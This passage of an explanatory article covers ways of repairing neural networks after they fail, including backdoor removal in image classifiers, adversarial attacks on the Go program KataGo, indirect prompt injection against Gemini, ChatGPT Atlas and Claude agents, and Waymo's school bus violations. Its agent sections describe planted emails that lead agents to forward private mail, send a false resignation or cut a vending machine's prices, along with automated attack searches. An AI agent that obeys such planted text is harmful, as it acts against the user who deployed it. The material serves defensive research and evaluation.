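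The study also tested HUDD on separate data, which its original evaluation had not done. HUDD was among the three best methods for accuracy on four of the five classifiers. On the network just described, it raised accuracy from 65.5% to about 69%, which supports the claim that its choice of images helps. But of the 10,000 test images, the retrained network got 659 wrong that it had previously got right, even though HUDD keeps the original training data to prevent this. HUDD also made all five networks easier to fool with small deliberate changes to an image.

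Gentler methods introduced fewer new errors but usually fixed fewer existing ones. DeepRepair, which fine-tunes a network on images made to resemble its failures, caused new errors on only 0.48% of test images on average. GenMuNN, a neuron-level method, caused almost no regressions but fixed no errors on four of the five networks. You et al. also tried combining the old and repaired networks, for instance by averaging the probabilities they gave to each label. In the example they describe in detail, this reduced regressions and kept accuracy fairly high, but it requires running both networks.

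Retraining can also replace one wrong answer with another. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studied small networks whose computations can be extracted as Python code. One network had to list the values in its input from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the network gave 4, 4, 1. A larger network trained on more examples, including many with ties, gave 4, 1, 1.

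On a simpler task, Lee and colleagues could check every possible input, which nobody can do for camera images. The network had to count how often each value occurs in a list of up to seven values. With six possible values, there are 335,922 such lists. One network scored 100% on a random sample but failed on a list of seven fours. It counted them correctly, but no training example had required the answer "seven", so that answer was not among its possible outputs. A second network of the same design failed on 42 lists, about one in 8,000. The researchers added training examples with counts of six and seven and retrained five networks from different random starting points. All five then answered every list correctly, so retraining left no regressions on this task.

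### Changing the weights directly

Retraining can change every weight, whereas direct weight repair changes only a small group of weights that seem responsible for the error, so one might expect it to cause fewer side effects.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced SHARPEN, a method whose uses include removing backdoors. These are triggers that an attacker hides in a network through its training data. For example, a small block of pixels might make the network label any picture a goldfish. The repair has three steps.

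1. SHARPEN runs the faulty network and a clean version of it on pictures that contain the trigger. It estimates how much each layer and neuron contributes to the answer in each version.
2. It selects the neurons whose contributions differ most.
3. It tries many random changes to those neurons' weights and moves towards the changes that score best. The score rewards removing the fault and keeping ordinary accuracy, and penalises large changes.

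For one network, this reduced the success rate of three kinds of backdoor by an average of 98.73% and lowered accuracy by 0.95%. The result depended on which neurons were changed. In one test, changing the selected neurons cut the backdoor's success rate by 99.12%, while changing randomly chosen ones cut it by 0.51%. Removing a backdoor took about 80 seconds on average. Accuracy usually fell by less than 2%, but in one case it fell by 11.3%.

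These results don't show that SHARPEN can repair ordinary rare errors, because Sun and colleagues tested it on backdoors, deliberately altered images and unfair treatment of groups. For backdoors, SHARPEN also compares the faulty network with a clean version, but developers whose network misses pedestrians behind umbrellas have no correct version to use.

In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested direct repair on more ordinary mistakes, such as confusing one class with another. They gave language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tools to inspect and edit a classifier's weights without gradient descent. For each mistake, the language model could test the network on eight misclassified images and 64 images whose labels should stay the same.

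The editors nearly always changed the final layer, which multiplies the features of an image by weights to give each class a score. A typical edit picks features that are stronger in the misclassified images than in the others. Write f for the features of an image, d for the chosen combination of features and β for the size of the edit. The scores become

new score of the correct class = old score + β × (d · f)

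new score of the wrong class = old score − β × (d · f)

Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog". If β × (d · f) is 0.8, the edit raises the "cat" score to 2.8 and lowers the "dog" score to 2.2, which fixes the error. For a picture of a dog with some of the same features, β × (d · f) might be 0.4. If its scores were 2.0 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog", they become 2.4 and 2.2, and the network now calls it a cat. Editing only a few weights can therefore affect many images, because every image passes through the same final layer.

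Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by its success rate minus its rate of side effects, so a perfect score is 1. On networks with standard training, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. The averages rose to 0.74 and 0.72 when the researchers had rehearsed similar edits while training the network. But in every case the edits lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 percentage points. The retraining in FuzzInsight lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.37 points. The two studies used different networks and errors, but the averages from You and colleagues, who tested both methods on the same networks, also favour retraining.

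Direct repair can be much more precise in small networks. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes networks that decide whether a clinical request can go to automated planning or needs escalation. The researchers planted a faulty rule in the networks, and a language model edited the weights to remove it. For each repair, they then searched about 20 million more requests for decisions that the edit had made wrong. Twelve of the 16 repairs had broken no decisions, and two had broken one each.

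### What a before-and-after test must measure

A fair test has to count the errors fixed and the correct answers broken separately, on the same inputs, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. In *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) compared ways of choosing and ordering images for retraining. The best results came from starting with the existing weights and ordering images by how much the network's internal response differed from its response to training images. But they measured accuracy on a test set that was half ordinary images and half altered copies. Suppose retraining raised accuracy on the altered half from 20% to 60% and lowered it on the ordinary half from 97% to 92%. The combined figure would rise from 58.5% to 76%, even though errors on ordinary images would more than double.

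The counts should also be broken down by the property that causes the failure, with the worst result reported as well as the average. They should measure failures rather than loss, because Yuan and colleagues found that loss and failure rate can change differently. Some of the properties tested should not have been used in the retraining. Otherwise, a good result shows only that the network can handle the weaknesses its developers already knew about.

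To show what caused an improvement, the developers also need to compare the retrained network with one that received the same amount of extra training without the selected errors. They should train each version several times. Lee and colleagues retrained five networks on a sorting task using the same method, and only one then sorted every possible input correctly. Reporting only that run would have greatly overstated the method's reliability.

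Another useful check is to give the repair method a network with nothing wrong. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) counts it as a false alarm if the method edits such a network, and as harm if an edit lowers the score by more than half a point. It measures a repair by how much of the lost performance it restores:

recovery = (score after repair − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

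If a fault lowers accuracy from 95% to 75% and the repair raises it to 91%, recovery is 0.8, the lowest value that counts as repaired. Calculating recovery requires knowing the network's accuracy without the fault, and no such score exists for a rare error that has been there since the first training run.

The number of test images limits what a clean result can show. If 5,000 ordinary images reveal no regressions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700 images, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a car that classifies thousands of images an hour could make several new errors on every trip.

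Finally, developers must test the network in the form in which it will run. To save memory and time, many devices store weights as 16-bit numbers, which in the most common format can't exceed 65,504. Some edits to the clinical networks set weights to 100,000 or more. The resulting networks worked in the original tests, but in 16-bit arithmetic most of them sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed escalation.

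## The Go program KataGo: retraining against an opponent that keeps searching

The repairs described so far had to pass tests that did not change in response to them. A repaired network may also face somebody who studies the new version and looks for its remaining mistakes. This has happened several times to KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo almost every time. Retraining KataGo stopped that opponent, but later ones found new ways to win.

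### How KataGo learns, and how it loses

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Given a board position, KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. Before moving, the program searches through promising moves and replies, using the network to judge the resulting positions. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. For a KataGo network from December 2023, 64 visits were enough for superhuman play.

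KataGo trains by playing against itself using search, and its network learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that the network with search is a stronger player than the network alone, so the network always has something better to imitate. The rules of Go determine who won, which gives training a built-in, exact test oracle. Self-play can still miss weaknesses, because the opponent is the same program with the same blind spots and may not exploit a mistake.

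Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network, which anyone can download and use in the same way. It therefore learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers stopped this without retraining. They added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing while its moves could still matter, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

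They trained a second attacker against the program with this rule, and it found a weakness that was harder to patch. The attacker lures KataGo into building a group of stones that loops around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the loop and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. Against the strongest network of June 2022, this cyclic attack won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

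David Wu's explanation starts with eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe from capture. One rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network had few examples from which to learn the exception.

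### Training from hand-written positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run began using hand-written positions, in which a cyclic attack was already under way, to start 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo played both sides and learned from the results. As online players found other dangerous loops, David Wu added more positions, and the share of games starting from them rose to a few tenths of a percent. Researchers call this adversarial training, which means retraining on inputs that an attacker or a search chose because the model fails on them.

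The retraining worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). After that it won again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a loop.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against later networks. The table shows the cyclic attackers' win rates. The computing shares include the training of the earlier attackers that each one started from.

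| KataGo network | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each network faced a different attacker, so the rise in win rate from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo was getting easier to beat. An attacker's win rate shows only that a weakness exists and that the attacker's training was enough to find it.

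The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to loops. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids a move that repeats an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, so the attacker's seemingly dead group survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

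KataGo's developer found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the research, he suggests that the network learned the usual case and missed the exception because the same shape comes up fairly often in real games where the rule makes no difference and the gift is harmless. The network had made the same kind of mistake with loops.

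In February 2024 he added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data. By the usual before-and-after test, this worked very well. By May the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attack's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

Then the researchers trained the cyclic attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network against the new network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The attacker learned to make larger, oblong loops and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. It also won 35% at that setting against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. The weakness therefore existed before the February repair, which did not fix it.

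### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair fixes only the weakness that the last attacker exploited, developers might keep making repairs until attackers can find no more weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues tried this with nine rounds of repair, starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker.

1. KataGo trained against a frozen copy of the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the other 82%.
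2. The researchers stopped when its win rate against that attacker levelled off.
3. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the repaired KataGo, until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its computing budget.
4. The next round began with the new attacker.

Making 18% of the games attack games was a compromise. KataGo learns from both players' moves in a self-play game but only from its own moves against an attacker, so the attack games supplied about 10% of the training data. In preliminary trials, raising that to 20% or more often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go. Games from all earlier rounds also stayed in the data, which probably helped KataGo keep beating old attackers.

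The repairs were fast and took relatively little compute. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. All nine repairs together took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers from all eight earlier rounds, but it occasionally lost to them, which is surprising because they play badly.

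The ninth attacker, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this attacker and all its predecessors took 26% as much computing as training the defender.

The researchers also tested the final version of KataGo against new attackers that had taken no part in the contest. They started from an early version of the original attacker that did not yet use loops, and trained it only against the final KataGo. It found its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing. Another new attacker, which started from the finished original attacker, won 91% at 512 visits.

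Nine rounds of retraining also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games against the network it started from, although it was still clearly superhuman.

The rounds show that a failed attack doesn't prove a network is safe. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they had trained against. If the project had ended after round eight, the repaired program might have looked secure. But the ninth attacker could also beat every earlier version of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits, so the round-eight network had been vulnerable all along. Its attacker had probably got stuck refining a poor strategy. The original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the approach that worked at high visits.

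### Changing the network's design

KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers calculate the values at each point of the board from nearby points in the previous layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which breaks down for large groups. Every layer of a vision transformer, by contrast, can combine information from the whole board.

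Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans. They then trained the original attacker against it for 409 GPU-days, and the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Before that training, the attacker had won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it had learned only from convolutional networks.

The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, so the likelier cause is self-play training or deep learning in general. A much deeper transformer might do better, but the one tested misjudged a loop even on an 11 by 11 board, where information has less distance to cover. It also had no adversarial training, so the experiment didn't test a new design combined with targeted retraining.

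### Known failures, variants and fresh searches

Developers can learn three different things from testing a repaired network, and the KataGo results come apart at exactly these points.

Replaying old attackers tests whether retraining has fixed the known failure. The May 2024 network and the final version from the nine rounds both did well on this test.

Testing on variants shows whether the network has learned something more general. Training KataGo from hand-written positions also protected it in full games against the original attacker, so it did learn something beyond those positions. But this did not extend smoothly to loops of other sizes or with other stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, and Tseng and colleagues expect that anyone who knows how to beat one cyclic attack can beat nearly all of them.

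Developers can find out how well the repaired network withstands a fresh search only by training a new attacker against it. Good results on variants are not enough. KataGo's developer lists many ways in which cyclic positions differ, including the loop's size, its eyes, and the number of empty points around each group. Suppose there were ten such features with three settings each, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If retraining taught KataGo to handle 99.9% of them, it would still fail on about 59, even though its expected failure rate on a random sample would be only 0.1%.

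As in the simulated driving tests, each position x adds p(x) × f(x) to the ordinary failure rate, where p(x) is the chance that the position comes up and f(x) is the chance that KataGo misplays it. An opponent who can steer the game to any position can pick the one with the largest f(x), so p(x) no longer matters. The opponent needs only one of the 59 combinations and can use it in every game. In real Go, KataGo must also play moves that let the opponent build the loop, but the attackers show that this is often possible.

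Adding attackers one at a time therefore makes slow progress. Like the image searches that got stuck in one faulty region, an attacker keeps using the first winning combination it finds, so the defender may learn about only one or two weaknesses per round.

### How much the attacks really prove

Retraining protects a user who can run more search against some attacks, though not against the ninth attacker. Both new attackers that beat the final KataGo at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, and the first had already stopped improving. By contrast, the original attacker had quickly learned to win at high visits against the network before it was retrained.

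The repairs were also small. KataGo's official training used attack positions in well under 1% of its games. The nine rounds used a larger share, but the defender met only nine opponents, and the 282 GPU-days of repair amount to 1.3% of the original network's training. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo could take too much compute to be practical. Nobody has tested this on a large scale. Because finding attacks takes far more compute than defending against them, Tseng and colleagues recommend developing attack methods that need less compute and would produce a wider variety of opponents to train against.

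How much a developer should worry also depends on who supplies the inputs. Pedestrians don't study a car's network to find inputs it gets wrong, so for a pedestrian detector the input distribution p(x) still matters, and a repair that handles most variants may greatly reduce harm. Go programs have opponents who can look for such inputs, and so do AI agents that read web pages or emails written by strangers. For these systems, a low failure rate on ordinary inputs is little evidence of what a determined attacker can do.

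### Newer networks

A different mixture of designs has given better results against old attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers, and trained this network and an ordinary convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games by the original cyclic attacker, the attack's estimated probability of success was 70.44% against the ordinary network and 23.91% against the mixed one. However, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which is the test that the earlier defences failed.

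In the March 2026 interview, David Wu said that because of the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the data will always lack some unusual combination of loop, eyes and surrounding groups.

KataGo now has newer networks than the ones the researchers attacked. Its training site lists a larger network from May 2024 and stronger ones from March and April 2026. By August 2026 there was also a transformer version, and *Transformers are here*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against any of these newer networks, so their resistance to a new search is unknown.

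## AI agents that read untrusted text: retraining as continuing maintenance

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf, for example by searching the web, sending email or buying things. It is often easier to reach than KataGo, whose opponents have to steer a whole game towards a position it misjudges. A stranger can put text in front of an agent by emailing the user.

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise her unread messages. One of them contains text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from her, and the agent then forwards her private emails to the sender. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, rather than talking to the agent. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls it agent hijacking.

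The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, explain that current models don't perfectly separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they shouldn't. The right response to a request depends on where it comes from. A request to send an invoice to an accountant is legitimate if the user typed it, but may be an attempt at theft if it appears on a web page.

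Greater general ability doesn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Versions better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

### Why developers automated the search

Google's testers found the first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but they soon couldn't keep up. Gemini's answers vary from one run to the next, so one trial isn't enough to judge an attack, and new versions of the model kept arriving. Handwritten attacks also covered too few situations to make good training data.

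Text is harder to search than images because a program can't adjust words in small steps, as it can the brightness of a photograph, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers can also restrict an attack on an image classifier to changes that leave the correct label intact, whereas someone who sends an email writes all of it, at any length and in any language. These differences matter more than the number of possible inputs, which is smaller for a passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^500) than for a small greyscale image (10^1888).

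Developers now use language models to attack agents. The attacking model writes a text, receives information about how the agent responded, and revises the text. A program can often serve as the test oracle, with no human needed, by checking whether the attack worked, such as whether the agent sent a secret to a particular address. A yes or no gives the search little guidance, so some of Google's searches also score how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

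### Gemini: old attacks and adapted attacks

Shi and colleagues put an invented secret, such as a passport number, in each test conversation. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event that contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded only if Gemini used one of its tools to pass the secret on. Real attackers can't see a victim's earlier conversation, so each search had to find one text that worked in many conversations.

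For every combination of secret, text format and tool, at least one of three search methods found a text that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of the test conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

The researchers then used such attacks to train Gemini 2.5.

1. They generated a varied set of conversations, tools and secrets.
2. The three searches found attacks that worked, and a language model expanded these into many thousands more.
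3. To obtain correct answers, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses that resisted the attack. A separate model filtered out any that did not fit the user's own request.
4. They fine-tuned Gemini on the attacks paired with these safe answers, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.
5. They ran the searches again, this time against Gemini 2.5.

Before the last step, they replayed attacks that the searches had found against Gemini 2.0. This test had 1,799 prompts and used five tools that the training had left out. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had stopped there. These are the success rates when each search could adapt its attack to the model under test:

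| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the six comparisons. But an attacker who chose the best method would still succeed in 53.6% of the email conversations and 94.6% of the calendar ones. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best text against the retrained model than against Gemini 2.0.

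Adaptation may not explain the whole gap between 18% and these figures. The two tests used different mixes of tasks, and the table shows only the best text from each search, while the 18% covers many texts.

The zero for beam search should also be read with caution. Shi and colleagues had earlier tried the three searches against eight other defences. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than attacks adapted to the defence. The researchers suspect that some defences deprive a search of useful feedback while leaving the model vulnerable. A developer therefore needs to test with both old and adapted attacks. The retest of Gemini 2.5 also used the same search methods that had supplied its training data, so it didn't test how the model would handle a different kind of attack.

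Shi and colleagues conclude that training on attacks need not damage ordinary ability. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. The score matched those of other top models at the time, which rules out a serious loss of general ability. But they give no score for a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attacks, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The table doesn't isolate the effect of retraining on security either, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, which the researchers think probably made it more susceptible to attacks in readable text.

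### Atlas: a loop without published results

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for Atlas, a web browser with a ChatGPT agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can try it several times in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over them.

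The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Some caused the agent to take tens or hundreds of harmful steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the chief executive the user's resignation.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The search then continues. By December 2025, OpenAI had released one such retrained agent to all Atlas users.

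In its account of this update, OpenAI reports no attack success rate before or after it, no measurement of the agent's ordinary ability and no results from attacking the retrained agent again. The account is evidence that the search found serious failures, but not that retraining fixed them. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which also keep changing, and says the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

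### GPT-Red: training the attacker and defenders together

OpenAI did publish measurements for a later attacker in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained this attacker alongside several defending models. The attacker earned a reward when it caused a failure using only text that a real attacker could control. A defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it could not do well by refusing to act.

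In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as KataGo's attackers kept using one winning combination. Training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. Part of the advantage came from practice against the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, only matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, but did considerably better when it could test its attempts first. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red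 would miss.

GPT-Red also worked against an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues tested the new model by letting GPT-Red query it repeatedly and revise its attacks, in scenarios that neither model's training had included. Fewer than 4% of the attempts succeeded. The new model was less secure on other tests, for which the researchers had held back the stronger half of one set of attacks (they trained it on the weaker half), some datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, although grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of them.

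The attacks behind the result below 4% were adapted to GPT-5.6 only in a limited sense. GPT-Red could revise its texts, but it had trained against defenders no newer than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Researchers beat KataGo's repaired networks by continuing to train their attacker against them, but Wallace and colleagues report no such test of GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had also trained less on attacks that use images or unfold over several messages.

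OpenAI states that the training left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected, but gives no scores alongside the statement.

### How well agents resisted attacks in 2026

Developers publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate therefore fell about 18-fold, from one in 27 to one in 476. At the new rate, and without other safeguards, an attacker who sent 10,000 such injections would still succeed about 21 times.

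The improvement was smaller on attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from competitions it had held earlier in the year. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 8.5%, about a third of the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6. The improvement may have been smaller because Astra's training prepared it best for attacks in GPT-Red's style. The Gray Swan attacks predated Astra's release and were not adapted to it, so an attacker who studied Astra might do better.

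Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 95% after 15 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to attack than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

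Later Claude models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic published their Gray Swan figures in separate system cards, and differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap between Astra and Opus 5. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its system card also covers prompt injection.

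### What developers add around the model

In one of Google's tests, a warning not to reveal private information, inserted after the untrusted text, reduced successful attacks far more than retraining did. With the warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar task was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, which had not had the new training. Against the retrained Gemini 2.5, the rate was 94.6% without the warning and 6.2% with it.

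A drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for example when a travel agent needs a passport number. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may work better in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra action, than against a longer attack.

Other safeguards check what goes into the model and what comes out. Claude Opus 5 has an optional mode in which one layer scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without these layers and never in 129 scenarios with them. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. Safeguards were less effective for Opus 4.6, reducing the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

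A developer can also require the agent to ask before it takes certain actions. OpenAI gives its agents a list of actions that need the user's approval, such as certain purchases and messages. It tested this policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the test covers a broader hazard than prompt injection. The policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful behaviour whenever it uses tools.

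All these measures depend on a model or a person detecting that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend combining them with designs such as CaMeL, in which the surrounding software treats the language model as an untrusted component. Users can limit the damage more simply by keeping an agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires access, as OpenAI advises for Atlas. An agent that isn't logged in to a user's bank account can't send money from it.

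## Waymo robotaxis and school buses: failures that continued after a fix

Waymo's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to fix the problem, although nobody was trying to make them fail. In the autumn of 2025, cameras in Atlanta and Austin filmed them passing buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo finished updating the software on all affected cars on 17 November. A year later, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

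### From the first video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

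The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review video from its own buses, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. None of the district's bus drivers had mentioned a problem. By 29 October the district had counted 12 violations, and its lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in fines and correct the fault, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

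Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated its software. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), put the total at 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo refused the district's demand that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

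In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had paused service, fixed the fault or planned a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo had already installed the remedy between 5 and 17 November, and no cars went back to a workshop.

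All 19 violations happened before the fix was complete. The district filmed them between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *VIDEO: Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Five of them came after Waymo's reply, while the company was still replacing the software, and the public record doesn't show which version those cars were running.

| Period | New violations in Austin | Software on Waymo's cars |
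|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | 14 | Before the update |
| 5 to 17 November | 5 | Update under way |
| 18 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | Updated |

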